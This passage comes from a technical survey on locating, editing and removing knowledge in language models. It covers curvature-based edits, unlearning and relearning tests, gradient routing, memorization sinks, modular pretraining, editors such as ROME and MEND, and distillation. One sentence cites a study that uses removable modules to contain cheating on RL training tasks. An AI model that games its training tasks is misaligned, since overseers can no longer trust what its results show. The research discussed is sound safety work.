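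To estimate the average curvature for a weight matrix W, they collected two sets of statistics over about 20 million tokens: how the inputs to W vary, and how the gradients at its output vary. The main directions of each give a new set of coordinates in which

W = sum over all i and j of cᵢⱼ uᵢvⱼᵀ

Here vⱼ is an input direction with strength μⱼ, uᵢ is an output direction with strength λᵢ, and cᵢⱼ is the size of W's component along that pair. The component's curvature is approximately λᵢμⱼ. The edit selects components from highest curvature to lowest until they account for a chosen share of the total curvature, then sets the rest to zero. If the output strengths are 3 and 1 and the input strengths are 4 and 1, the four products are 12, 4, 3 and 1, which sum to 20. With a share of 60%, the edit keeps only the first component, since 12 is 60% of 20.

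Merullo and colleagues used that share on two of the three MLP matrices in layers 23 to 25 of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 2. After the edit, the model could exactly complete 3.4% of a set of memorized training passages, down from 99.9%. On famous historical quotations, which were not used to tune the edit, the rate fell to 16.1%. A rival method that learns a mask from examples to forget left 60.0% of the quotations intact. General prediction got somewhat worse, with perplexity on ordinary text rising from 19.0 to 22.8.

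The effect on other abilities varied a great deal:

| Ability | Share of original performance kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Answering questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
| Answering factual questions from memory | 74–86% |
| Arithmetic | 66–74% |
| Reciting memorized text | 3–16% |

In one word problem, the edited model followed exactly the same steps as the original, but then added 20, 80 and 160 to get 220 instead of 260. Merullo and colleagues can't say whether the model memorized many sums or calculates them with precise mechanisms that few other tasks use. On factual questions, accuracy fell most for the rarer kinds of fact. It fell by 78% for the chief executives of companies, but changed by only a few points for the most common kinds.

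Curvature may not be essential to this result. A simpler edit, which removes W's smallest components without using any data, did about as well in the 7-billion-parameter model, leaving 3.0% of the passages and 17.5% of the quotations. Curvature had a clearer advantage in the 1-billion-parameter version, where the curvature-based edit left 27.7% of the quotations and the simpler edit left 39.6%.

The text may still be in the model despite the low recitation rate. When Merullo and colleagues perturbed the position of the prompts, the average length of the longest exact match rose from 6.6 tokens to 13.3. They don't claim to have fully removed the memories, and they expect that further training would bring some back.

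### Does entanglement make removal more costly?

These side effects fit a common view in interpretability research that removal does more damage when the unwanted knowledge shares structure with knowledge worth keeping. Earlier studies varied the data or the unlearning algorithm. *Entangled Representations Amplify Collateral Damage in Unlearning* (Wybitul, Rudner and Schroeder de Witt, September 2026) kept both fixed and varied the model.

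They trained six models with 254 million parameters on English Wikipedia. Biology, the knowledge to be removed, made up about 3.7% of the text. They used a method that steers biology into a small part of each layer, applying it during the last 0%, 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of each model's training. They then used the Variance Entanglement Score to measure how entangled biology was with the other topics in each finished model. For each of 1,024 sampled texts, they averaged the final layer's hidden states into one vector and scaled it to length 1. The score compares how widely the vectors spread within each domain with how far apart the domains are. It falls if the domains move apart while the spread within each stays the same.

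Two other measures of distance also showed biology becoming more separate as the share of special training grew. The biggest change came between 40% and 60%, so the models are closer to two groups than to a smooth series.

Wybitul and colleagues ran three unlearning algorithms on every model, giving the algorithms no information about how the model had learned. They compared the results at the point where the average error per token on biology had risen by 0.4, which lowers the probability of a typical correct token by about a third. The retain cost is the rise in error on unrelated topics at that point.

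| Algorithm | What it does | Retain cost in the least entangled models, compared with the most entangled |
|---|---|---|
| WGA | Raises the error on biology, especially for confident predictions, and lowers it on other text | About 4 times lower |
| WDR | Trains on other text while pushing the weights away from their starting values | About 1.3 times lower |
| RMU | Pushes hidden states for biology towards random directions and holds those for other text in place | About 4 times lower |

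The direction is consistent, but the evidence is uneven. The WDR results lie within each other's margins of error, and under RMU one of the entangled models did as well as the separated ones. Side effects on neighbouring subjects such as medicine and chemistry were again about four times smaller in the separated models under WGA, but showed no clear pattern under RMU. RMU's side effects were also about a hundred times smaller than WDR's throughout, so the choice of algorithm mattered more than the choice of model. This could mean that RMU is precise or that it changes little of what the model knows, and the study has no relearning test to distinguish the two.

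Wybitul and colleagues acknowledge that their training method may have changed more than entanglement. Location is the most obvious candidate, since the method works by concentrating biology in a few attention heads and neurons. Lee's experiments make location a less likely explanation, because unlearning in the neurons that actually stored the facts did no better than unlearning in the wrong ones. But those experiments used invented facts, and a stronger test would vary entanglement and concentration separately.

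### Relearning a skill

A relearning test is harder to interpret for a skill than for a fact. If a model has truly lost Alice's email address, training on Bob's won't restore it. But a model that has lost Python can relearn it from any Python programs, helped by what it knows about other programming languages, so quick recovery is only weak evidence that the skill had survived. The unlearned model should instead be compared with a similar model that was never trained on the domain. Wybitul and colleagues used such a model, trained on Wikipedia without biology, to decide when to stop unlearning. Training it and the unlearned models on the same biology data would show whether the unlearned ones learn faster.

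*Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) ran relearning tests on WMDP, a benchmark of hazardous knowledge in biology and cybersecurity, and on a dataset called Years. Existing unlearning methods mostly changed the model's hidden states along their dominant directions, where the states vary most. Relearning easily reversed these changes. Changes along minor directions were much harder to reverse, and a method that targets those directions allowed less of the knowledge to return.

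A single linear layer shows why this is plausible. A training step changes the layer's weights in proportion to its inputs, and those inputs then multiply the changed weights, so the effect on the output grows with the square of the input. If the input is 10 along one direction and 1 along another, a step changes the output 100 times as much through the first as through the second. Unlearning and relearning therefore both act mostly through directions with large inputs. Merullo's edit acts mostly on minor directions, so it might resist relearning better than its developers expect, though they didn't test this. However, WMDP consists of multiple-choice questions, and a model that fails them has lost something closer to a body of facts than a practical skill.

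A skill could also return in a different place. Chen and colleagues tracked circuits during fine-tuning and found that they shifted, especially for tasks that rely on attention. Relearning a skill is also fine-tuning, so destroying the components that once carried it may not stop others from taking it up.

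## Can training fix in advance where knowledge will be stored?

A developer who knows before training which knowledge must be removed can choose where the model stores it, instead of searching for it later. In *Gradient Routing*, Cloud, Goldman-Wetzler and colleagues (2024) proposed a general method for this. They mask gradients so that the unwanted material changes only a reserved part of the network, then delete that part after training. Boglioni and colleagues used similar masks to build a test with known storage sites, but Cloud and colleagues intend theirs as a safeguard.

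Data filtering, the obvious alternative, leaves the unwanted text out of the training data. It works well if the developer can recognise all of that text, but labels are expensive and often wrong. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, cite a classifier that catches 98% of hazardous biology text. Only 44% of what it flags is hazardous, so filtering with it discards over 8% of the training data. A developer who wants to discard less has to let more hazardous text through.

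### One masked update

Gradient routing has three steps:

1. Label some of the training text as unwanted.
2. Run all the text through the whole network as usual, but block the updates that labelled text would make outside the reserved region.
3. After training, delete the reserved region.

Suppose a tiny model has an ordinary weight g and a reserved weight r, both starting at 0. Its score on any biology sentence is g + r, and the right score is 1. If the error is ½(g + r − 1)², the gradient for each weight is g + r − 1, which starts at −1. With a step size of 0.5, ordinary training moves (g, r) from (0, 0) to (0.5, 0.5). If the sentence is labelled as biology, a mask of (0, 1) multiplies the gradient, weight by weight:

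new (g, r) = (0, 0) − 0.5 × (0 × −1, 1 × −1) = (0, 0.5)

Two more masked steps bring r to 0.75 and then 0.875. Deleting r at this point would return the score to 0.

Now the model reads an unlabelled biology sentence. The score is already 0.875, so the gradient is only −0.125, and an ordinary step adds 0.0625 to each weight. This raises the score to exactly 1, so further biology sentences don't change the weights. Deleting r leaves a score of 0.0625.

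If the developer had used the same labels for filtering, the unlabelled sentence would have been the first biology the model was trained on. It would have moved the weights to (0.5, 0.5), giving a score of 1, and there would be no reserved weight to delete.

Cloud and colleagues call this effect absorption. In their account, labelled text creates features in the reserved region that also help to predict related unlabelled text. This leaves less error for the rest of the network to learn from. The order of the sentences matters in the toy model. If the unlabelled sentence had come first, g would have risen to 0.5 and stayed there.

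### Evidence for absorption

Cloud and colleagues trained a 303-million-parameter model in which predictions of the word "California" could write to only one dimension of the residual stream in the middle layers. That dimension also became associated with "Oregon", "Texas" and "Sacramento", which the researchers had not routed. This is weak evidence, because models tend to give related words similar output vectors whatever the training method.

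Better evidence came from a 28-million-parameter model trained on children's stories, where the forget set was every story that mentioned forests, trees or woodlands. When only some of these stories were labelled, gradient routing removed more of the knowledge than filtering did. An older design, DEMix, sends labelled text through one module and all other text through another, and it failed unless every forget story had a label. This failure is expected if gradient routing works by absorption, because DEMix switches off the module for labelled text when it reads unlabelled text, so that module can't absorb anything from it.

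In a 0.7-billion-parameter model, they routed only 20 tokens (words and word pieces) related to virology, such as "virus" and "vaccine". Deleting the reserved neurons damaged the model broadly, raising the error per token by 1.69 on hazardous biology and by 1.94 on ordinary web text. They then repaired the model with 32 training steps on ordinary text and retrained it on two biology examples. Afterwards, the error was still 0.18 above its original level on biology, compared with 0.03 on ordinary text. Leaving the 20 routed tokens out of the calculation barely changed the biology figure, so the effect extended beyond those tokens.

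### A stricter mask

Shilov and colleagues developed a stricter version, selective gradient masking, which calculates all the gradients normally and then sets those outside the reserved region to zero. Cloud's version instead blocks the error signal as it passes back through certain activations, which distorts the updates to other weights and still lets some ordinary weights learn from labelled text.

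It also prepares the model for the deletion. The researchers switch the reserved region off while training on a sample of text known to be harmless, so the rest of the network learns to work without it. Text labelled as unwanted still updates only the reserved region, and unlabelled text trains the whole network.

They first trained a 64-million-parameter model on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the knowledge to remove. In each layer, they reserved one of 32 attention heads and 64 of 2,048 MLP neurons for Spanish. They then hid the labels of a random share of the Spanish stories. At every share above zero, masking removed more Spanish than filtering did. With 1% of the labels hidden, it removed almost as much as a perfect filter. Masking also made the model's English somewhat worse, about equal to the filtered model's after 80% of its training.

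To measure how much Spanish ended up outside the reserved region, they compared the masked model with ordinary ones:

leakage = (Spanish tokens an ordinary model needs to do equally well) / (unlabelled Spanish tokens the masked model saw)

In one run, the masked model saw 144 million unlabelled Spanish tokens. After the deletion, it predicted Spanish as well as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, a leakage of 0.7%. For filtering, leakage is 100% by definition. In the 64-million-parameter model, leakage stayed between 0.5% and 2% with up to 40% of the Spanish unlabelled. It was higher in smaller models, down to 8 million parameters.

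These figures are probably optimistic. Deleting part of a network can make the probabilities of some words extremely low, which overstates how much knowledge was removed. Shilov and colleagues corrected for this in their other comparisons but not in their leakage measurements. They also hid labels at random, so the unlabelled stories closely resembled the labelled ones. A real classifier is more likely to miss unusual examples, which the reserved region may be less able to absorb.

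Shilov and colleagues also looked for absorption in the gradients. Relative to the size of the weights, unlabeled Spanish text produced larger updates in the reserved weights than in the ordinary ones. But Spanish and English text updated the ordinary weights by similar amounts, which is hard to explain given such low leakage. They suggest that the direction of the updates matters as well as their size. Wybitul and colleagues, who used this method to build models whose knowledge was entangled to different degrees, saw another possible sign of absorption. In the model's hidden states, articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment, which had no biology label, also moved away from unrelated topics, though much less than biology articles did.

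### Masking against filtering on Wikipedia

The more realistic test used English Wikipedia and a 254-million-parameter model, with biology as the forget set. Shilov and colleagues compared masking with two filters. The weak filter removed articles classified as biology, and the strict one also removed articles on medicine, chemistry and the environment. All runs used the same amount of computation.

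The table converts each model's error into lost training. A loss of 95% means an ordinary model would do equally well after 5% of its training. A negative number means the model did better than the ordinary one. This is possible because the filtered runs used the freed computation to train on more text about other topics. The last column shows how many more training steps, on a mix of biology and other text, each model needed to match the ordinary model on biology.

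| Method | Biology | Medicine, chemistry, environment | General topics | Steps to relearn biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weak filter | 95% | 7% | −10% | 325 |
| Strict filter | 96% | 67% | −15% | 350 |
| Selective gradient masking | 99% | 38% | 5% | 350 |

Masking removed the most biology and kept more of the neighbouring subjects than the strict filter did. Its penalty on general topics was 5% by this calculation, although the paper also gives 6%. Cloud's original version had a far larger penalty, ending up roughly where the weakly filtered model had been a fifth of the way through training. Results were similar when the researchers removed military topics instead of biology.

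Masking was much more durable than unlearning applied after training. A model treated with RMU, which scrambles the hidden states for the unwanted topic, recovered its biology knowledge in 50 training steps, or about 13 million tokens of biology text. The masked model needed 92 million tokens.

The comparison with filtering is closer than it looks, because the masked model was also worse on general topics than either filtered model. Shilov and colleagues repeated the relearning test with filtered models that they had stopped training early, when their general ability roughly matched the masked model's. In this test, the masked model took about as long to recover as the weakly filtered model. The masked model's error on biology also fell faster at first, which they take as a sign that some of the removal was superficial.

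Deletion also caused less of the forgetting than the table suggests. The masked model had already lost 85% on biology before deletion, so it had never learned the subject well, probably because the few reserved neurons and heads couldn't hold much. That is fine for a developer who wants the knowledge gone, but it rules out offering the full model to trusted biologists. With a larger reserved region and looser masks, the loss was 30% before deletion and 88% after, so the model learned more biology but also kept more of it after deletion.

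These experiments measured only prediction error, and the models were too small for useful tests of dangerous skills. Shilov and colleagues expect that, as with filtering, a user could still put the missing information in the prompt.

### Sinks for memorized passages

Filtering by topic doesn't help when a developer wants a model to learn from a passage without being able to recite it, because the unwanted and useful knowledge come from the same text. In *Memorization Sinks*, Ghosal, Maini and Raghunathan (2025) first tried masking, so that repeated passages updated only one set of MLP neurons, the memorization neurons, and all other text updated only the rest, the general neurons. Even with every neuron in place, the model generalized worse than an ordinary one because the general neurons learned nothing from the repeated passages. Deleting the memorization neurons made it worse still, and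 the damage grew with training.

The second problem arises because masking an update doesn't stop the reserved neurons from affecting the output, so the general neurons come to depend on them. Shilov's method counteracts this by switching off the reserved region for some of the text.

Ghosal and colleagues solved both problems differently. In their main small-scale setup, 70% of the MLP neurons are shared and learn from all the text. The other 30% form a pool of sinks. Each passage has an identifier that switches on only 30% of the pool, and the same 30% each time the passage appears. The shared neurons can memorize a passage too, but training on other text tends to overwrite what they have memorized before the passage comes up again. The passage's sinks change less in between, so the memory builds up there. After training, the developer deletes the whole pool.

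They tested this with 100 children's stories, each repeated 128 times. An ordinary model predicted the repeated stories almost perfectly. In a model trained with sinks, deleting the sinks raised the error on those stories to about 66% of the error of a model that had not memorized them, while performance on new stories stayed close to that of an ordinarily trained model. They also trained models with 360 million and 1.7 billion parameters on web text with some repeated stories. Deleting the sinks closed at least half of the gap between the error on repeated stories and the error on new ones.

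The remaining gap means that some memorization survived, and the experiments didn't test whether an attacker could extract the passages. The method also needs consistent identifiers. It tolerated errors in 10% of them but worked much worse with errors in 50%. Nor can it delete one passage on request without affecting others. If each passage uses a random 30% of the pool, any two passages share about 30% of their sinks, so deleting the sinks of one would damage the memory of others.

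### Removable modules at a larger scale

In *Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control*, Roland, Cubuktepe and colleagues (2026) tested a version called GRAM on models with up to 5 billion parameters. They added small modules next to each ordinary MLP layer, one for each sensitive subject. Training text on a subject always updates that subject's module and sometimes updates the rest of the network too. The developer can then switch the modules on or off for different users.

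They report a compute ratio, which is the fraction of an ordinary model's training needed to reach the same error. A ratio of 1 means the model does as well as the ordinary one. In a 26-million-parameter model with four removable story topics, GRAM averaged 0.95 on the topics left on, and separately trained filtered models averaged 0.96. On the remaining topics, the ratios were 0.94 and 0.96. Switching off stories about deadlines lowered the ratio on that topic to 0.61, and filtering them out lowered it to 0.65. Neither ratio was close to zero, presumably because a story about a deadline is mostly ordinary English.

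The more realistic experiment used 800-million-parameter models and four subjects: virology, cybersecurity, nuclear physics and the programming language Lisp. GRAM did as well as filtering at both keeping and removing knowledge. But so did a simpler method, which trains a model without the sensitive text and then adds each subject in a separate LoRA module. So developers don't need gradient routing to make knowledge removable if all the sensitive text is labeled. When some of it was unlabeled, GRAM removed far more knowledge than either filtering or the LoRA method.

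As the models grew from 50 million to 5 billion parameters, filtering removed more of the unwanted ability relative to ordinary training, and GRAM stayed close to filtering. This is better evidence about scale than Shilov's leakage trend, which covers only tiny models. GRAM also resisted relearning about as well as filtering did, but the attack used only about half a million tokens. Shilov's masked model needed 92 million to recover fully, so a stronger attack might reveal differences between GRAM and filtering. Roland and colleagues expect a larger attack to recover some of the knowledge even from filtered models.

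Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026) ran a still larger trial in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*. They added removable modules to pretrained models with up to 32 billion parameters, but the modules were meant to contain cheating on training tasks rather than knowledge.

### What this says about ordinary models

These results show that a transformer can keep a subject largely within a region chosen in advance, but the masks or switches created the separation, so ordinary training may not produce it. Ghosal and colleagues found evidence that it often doesn't. They used integrated gradients to find the neurons behind memorized text in an ordinary model, then deleted them. This worked well for random strings of tokens but poorly for repeated stories that resembled the rest of the training data. They also proved that training a simplified linear network tends to store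 such memories using the same features that serve general ability.

The success of designed locations doesn't support ROME's choice of layer or any other map of an ordinary model. Such maps may have been of so little use for removal because ordinary models mostly lack the separation the maps are meant to show. Designed locations also help only with knowledge that developers chose to set apart before training. A developer can plan for virology, but not for a president who leaves office next year or a person who asks for their address to be removed after the model's release.

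## Can weights be edited well without localization?

Developers usually want a "surgical" edit when they have to change a fact that nobody set apart before training. "Surgical" can mean that the edit changes few weights, that it has few side effects, or that it changes the weights where the model stores the fact. An edit can be small and free of side effects without changing the weights that store the fact. In the invented Space Needle network, adding one weight on neuron A changed the answer to "Portland" and affected no other landmark, although neuron A had not contributed to the old answer. Lee, Hwang and colleagues found something similar in real models, where unlearning in neurons that had not learned the facts scored as well as unlearning in those that had.

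How we count the changed weights also matters. In the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA 3, the second matrix of an MLP layer has 14,336 × 4,096 weights, or 58.7 million. A rank-8 LoRA module for this matrix has only 8 × (14,336 + 4,096) = 147,456 trainable parameters. But merging the module into the matrix can change all 58.7 million weights, and so can a single ROME edit, because both methods limit the rank of the change rather than the number of weights changed.

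### Editors that don't look for the fact

Fine-tuning trains the model on the new answer and lets the gradient determine how each weight changes. To limit unintended changes, researchers train only one layer, cap how far each weight can move, or use LoRA. Yang, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-tuning Done Right in Model Editing*, argue that the usual fine-tuning baselines are needlessly weak. One of them, FT-L, trains the model only on the last token of the answer, so the model doesn't learn to produce the start of a long name. A later version, FT-M, trains it on the whole answer. Both normally change the layer that causal tracing identified for ROME, so even these baselines rely on localization.

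MEND is a learned editor that doesn't need to find where a fact is stored. It trains a second network, called a hypernetwork, on many example edits to turn the gradient for a new fact into a weight change that makes the new answer likely and leaves unrelated predictions alone. This is practical because the gradient of a weight matrix for a single token is a column of numbers times a row, so for a matrix of the size above, the hypernetwork can work with 18,432 numbers instead of 58.7 million.

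Other editors leave the original weights alone and store the new facts in an external memory:

- SERAC keeps a list of edits. A classifier decides whether a question falls under one of them, and if so, a small second model answers it.
- GRACE stores an activation from one layer as a key, together with a replacement output. If a later prompt produces an activation close enough to the key, GRACE substitutes the stored output.
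- WISE adds a side memory for edited facts and a router that sends each question to either the side memory or the original weights.

All three editors depend on recognising when an edit applies. Suppose GRACE has stored the key (1, 0) with a radius of 0.5. A rewording that produces (0.8, 0.3) is 0.36 away and triggers the edit, but one that produces (0.6, 0.8) is 0.89 away and gets the old answer. A larger radius would include the second rewording, but also more unrelated prompts. These editors also can't erase a fact, because anyone who has the weights can detach the memory and recover the original model.

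### Results under realistic conditions

Most editing tests make the task easier than it would be in use. They feed the model the correct beginning of the answer as it responds (teacher forcing), cut off the output at the length of the right answer, and give credit for partial matches. *The Mirage of Model Editing* instead put task instructions before each question, let the model write and end its own answer, and had another language model judge the result. The table shows the percentages for the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on QAEdit.

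| Editor | Success after a single edit | Success after 1,000 edits in a row | Answers to unrelated questions left unchanged after 1,000 edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 61.1 | 53.1 | 7.2 |
| ROME | 58.5 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| MEMIT | 55.2 | 0.2 | 0.0 |
| MEND | 33.3 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| WISE | 21.6 | 19.5 | 18.4 |
| GRACE | 1.2 | 1.5 | 100.0 |

For single edits, fine-tuning and ROME were about equally good, though ROME was ahead in LLaMA 3, at 69.1% against 56.0%. After 1,000 edits, only FT-M still produced the new answers about half the time, but it had also changed nearly all of the model's answers to unrelated questions. GRACE had no side effects, but almost none of its edits worked. They often failed to trigger. In LLaMA 3, adding task instructions cut GRACE's success from 99.8% to 41.2%, even with teacher forcing. When the model did give the right answer, it often kept writing and added something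 wrong.

*ALOE* (2026) found the same pattern in other tests with long series of edits. ROME, MEMIT and MEND lost nearly all their edits in two Llama models, and GRACE almost never gave the edited answer when a question was reworded. In *Towards Scalable Lifelong Knowledge Editing with Selective Knowledge Suppression* (2026), editors that retrieve stored facts when a question calls for them did better over 1,000 edits than fine-tuning, ROME, MEMIT or AlphaEdit. A developer who only needs correct answers may therefore not need to edit the weights.

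### Training on all the edits together

Yang and colleagues attributed much of fine-tuning's poor record in editing to the order of training. Researchers usually train a model on each fact until it has learned it and never return to that fact, whereas ordinary fine-tuning makes several passes through the whole dataset. When Yang and colleagues edited 1,000 facts into LLaMA 3 one after another with the fine-tuning method FT-M, the model retained 96% of the last fifth but 51% of the first fifth. Making repeated passes through all the facts raised overall success from 75.3% to 99.7% on one dataset and from 80.0% to 99.9% on another. General ability still suffered until they also based each update on a batch of facts instead of a single one.

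Yang and colleagues then looked for the best place to train in LLaMA 3, trying five options in each of the 32 layers: the whole layer, all of its attention, its whole MLP, and each of two MLP matrices. Training at nearly all of the 160 sites gave almost perfect success on the edited prompts. They conclude that the capacity to acquire knowledge is widely distributed. As with ROME, though, success at many sites doesn't show where the model stored the old facts.

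The sites differed more on the other measures. Edits in layers 3–8 carried over best to rewordings, with a smaller peak in layers 20–25. Training a single MLP matrix in a later layer best preserved general ability. Training the whole network or several layers at once worked poorly and damaged the model. So restricting which weights were trained helped, and the choice of site mattered, but trial edits were enough to choose the site.

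The resulting method, LocFT-BF, trains one matrix in layer 22 of LLaMA 3 and one in layer 6 of Qwen 2.5. The table gives percentages after 3,000 edits from ZSRE, with the model writing its own answers. "General" is the average score on five ordinary tasks, including MMLU and school mathematics.

| Editor | LLaMA 3, edited prompts | LLaMA 3, rewordings | LLaMA 3, general | Qwen 2.5, edited prompts | Qwen 2.5, rewordings | Qwen 2.5, general |
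|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No edits | – | – | 57.3 | – | – | 58.5 |
| LocFT-BF | 99.0 | 75.8 | 57.0 | 98.9 | 74.4 | 59.1 |
| RLEdit, a hypernetwork | 66.7 | 59.4 | 57.4 | 54.6 | 47.6 | 60.7 |
| AlphaEdit | 64.5 | 40.6 | 54.7 | 2.7 | 2.3 | 16.3 |
| MEMIT | 26.2 | 23.3 | 25.7 | 39.6 | 32.1 | 47.9 |

Fine-tuning also took 0.27 seconds per edit in LLaMA 3, compared with 9.9 for MEMIT and 12.3 for AlphaEdit. But on CounterFact's rewordings, MEMIT scored 48.5% in LLaMA 3 and LocFT-BF scored 33.2%. Yang and colleagues attribute this gap to the irrelevant text that these prompts put before the edited statement, which MEMIT's editing procedure accounts for. LocFT-BF overtook MEMIT when they added similar examples to its training data.

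Unlike most of the other editors, LocFT-BF can return to every fact, so the comparison isn't purely between fine-tuning and locate-then-edit. MEMIT also works best when it receives all its edits in one batch, according to *The Mirage of Model Editing*. When Liu and colleagues trained a new LoRA module at each editing step and merged it into the model, the edits deteriorated rapidly over a long series, as MEND's did. If facts arrive one at a time, a developer has to keep the earlier ones and train on the whole collection again. Yang and colleagues consider this manageable because the collection is tiny compared with the pretraining data.

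### A small edit with large side effects

Yang and colleagues measured general ability but not whether the model kept its answers to unrelated factual prompts. In *KLOD*, Jeong, Kim and Kang (2026) repeated the experiment with 3,000 edits and added this measure. On CounterFact, LLaMA 3 kept only 1.9% of its original predictions on unrelated prompts after LocFT-BF, even though the edits changed only one matrix. Its general ability score also fell from 62.1 to 41.9, whereas Yang and colleagues saw almost no drop on the same dataset. On ZSRE, it kept 51.2% of its predictions on unrelated prompts and lost no general ability.

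Jeong and colleagues blame the training objective. Ordinary fine-tuning raises the probability of the new answer regardless of how the alternatives change, and it continues to do so after the new answer is clearly the most likely. Their objective stops raising that probability once it reaches 0.85 and penalises changes in the relative probabilities of all the other tokens. Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.6, "Tacoma" 0.3 and "Portland" 0.1. If an edit raises "Portland" to 0.85, the remaining 0.15 should still be split two to one, with 0.10 for "Seattle" and 0.05 for "Tacoma". Another penalty keeps the predictions at earlier positions in the prompt unchanged.

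Training the same matrix with this objective raised the share of unrelated predictions preserved in LLaMA 3 from 1.9% to 44.8%, though more than half still changed. Success on rewordings fell from 55.8% to 47.4%, so part of the gain may come from weaker generalization. In Qwen 2.5, preservation rose from 8.1% to 29.5%, and success on rewordings also rose, from 55.2% to 68.1%. The edited location was the same in each comparison, so a study that varies only the location can miss a major cause of side effects.

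This objective would be a poor choice for erasure, because it deliberately keeps "Seattle" as the leading alternative.

### Removing knowledge by distillation

Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025), in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, removed knowledge without choosing which part of the model to edit. They first tested whether a model that behaves as if it never learned something has actually lost that knowledge. They trained a 100-million-parameter model on a billion tokens each of English and Korean, with Korean as the knowledge to remove, and an "oracle" model on English alone. They then trained the bilingual model until its output probabilities closely matched the oracle's in both languages.

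Judged by outputs alone, this would count as ideal unlearning. But when they trained both models on Korean, the bilingual model relearned it much faster than the oracle. They also trained a randomly initialized model to match the same outputs, and it relearned Korean about as slowly as the oracle. The bilingual model's old weights must therefore have kept something that didn't show in its outputs.

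Training one model to reproduce another's outputs is called distillation, and many developers already use it to make smaller models. Lee and colleagues next replaced the oracle with a model that had gone through ordinary unlearning and distilled it into a new model with random weights. The new model kept the wanted skill and resisted relearning much better than the unlearned model did. The result still depends on the unlearning method. In a test that removed multiplication and division, one method left 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction and 6.8% on the removed skills. Another left 80% and 1.3%, and distilling from the model it produced worked better.

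Starting from random weights is expensive, so they developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages every weight of the unlearned model and then repairs the model by distillation:

damaged weight = (1 − α) × unlearned weight + α × β × random number

With α = 0.6 and β = 0.1, a weight of 0.8 and a random draw of 0.5 give a new weight of 0.32 + 0.03 = 0.35. A larger α slows relearning but lengthens the repair. At its strongest setting, UNDO resisted relearning as well as a model retrained on perfectly filtered data. It used 60–80% as much computation and needed labels for only 0.01% of the pretraining data.

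The results were weaker on the WMDP benchmark, where Lee and colleagues used Gemma 2 2B. UNDO slowed relearning in both biology and cybersecurity, but MMLU scores were 4.88% lower on average, and other methods achieved a similar balance. Lee and colleagues suspect they repaired the model too little, since the distillation data amounted to only 0.015% of the original pretraining corpus.

Distillation changes every weight, yet in the language and arithmetic tests it usually restored the wanted skill to at least 95% of its level before the damage. That much training is reasonable for removing a dangerous capability, especially if the developer was going to distil the model anyway, but it is far too much for correcting the name of one president.

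### The cost of finding a site

A hypothetical example compares the compute needed for tracing with the compute needed to try an edit at every layer. For a 12-token prompt in a 28-layer model, tracing one fact with 10 noise samples takes 12 × 28 × 10 = 3,360 restored runs. Trying an edit at each layer for 100 development facts takes 2,800 edits. If each edit needs 20 training steps, and a step takes about as much compute as three runs, the edits take the equivalent of 168,000 runs, as much as tracing 50 facts.

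A developer does this sweep once for all facts, but choosing each fact's layer by tracing requires a new trace each time. For 10,000 facts, tracing would take 33.6 million runs. The difference shrinks or disappears if tracing only has to choose one layer for the whole model from a small sample, or if the editor trains on many versions of each prompt.

A sweep can still be slow. At 0.27 seconds per edit, making 1,000 edits at each of the 160 sites that Yang and colleagues tried in LLaMA 3 would take about 12 hours, not counting testing. They considered a full search too computationally demanding for the 72-billion-parameter Qwen 2.5, so they adapted the best layer from the 7-billion-parameter version. Using the same layer number worked, as did using the same relative depth, where the 7th of 28 layers corresponds to the 20th of 80. With 100,000 edits, the large model gave the new answer 99.8%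 of the time on the edited prompts and 57.6% on rewordings, while its general score fell from 64.8 to 62.5.

### Where a map could still help

Localization could shorten the search for where to edit a large model, where every trial edit takes a lot of compute. To be useful for this, it would have to work better than editing at the same relative depth that worked in a smaller model, and nobody appears to have compared the two.

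Localization may be more useful for checking erasure. The Korean experiment shows that a model can behave as if it had never learned something and still relearn it quickly. If researchers know some of the weights or hidden states that carried the knowledge, they can check those places for traces of it, as Hong and colleagues did with their concept vectors. Any traces would show that the removal was incomplete, but a model without them may still have kept the knowledge elsewhere.

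A map can also explain why an edit failed. For example, if a model still picks a supposedly erased fact in multiple-choice questions, Guo and colleagues' results suggest trying earlier layers. The developer still has to test whether editing there works.

### A procedure for choosing which weights to change

1. Decide whether the goal is to override a fact or to erase it. Set aside some wordings for the edit, others for choosing the site, and a third group for the final test.
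2. List a few candidate supports. These could be single MLP matrices at several depths, the site that a localization method suggests, and a LoRA module. Include training on all the weights as a comparison.
3. For each located support, draw several random ones with the same number of weights and the same kind of component. Tune the learning rate separately for every support, and allow the same total change in the weights.
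4. Test the edits on the held-out wordings and in other formats, such as multiple choice. Let the model write its own answer and decide when to stop.
5. Compare side effects at equal levels of success, because a weak edit naturally does little damage. Check similar subjects, other facts about the edited subject, and general ability. The tests should be broad: *Beyond Local Edits* (2026) found that editors with good scores on the usual benchmarks fell below 90, and sometimes below 60, on a wider one.
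6. If the goal is erasure, run a relearning test that trains every layer. Try several learning rates and report the one that recovers the most. Compare the result with a similar model that never learned the material.
7. Prefer the located support only if it beats the random ones by more than they differ from each other. If the margin is tiny, as it was for Qian and colleagues on TOFU, choose the cheapest support that passes the tests.
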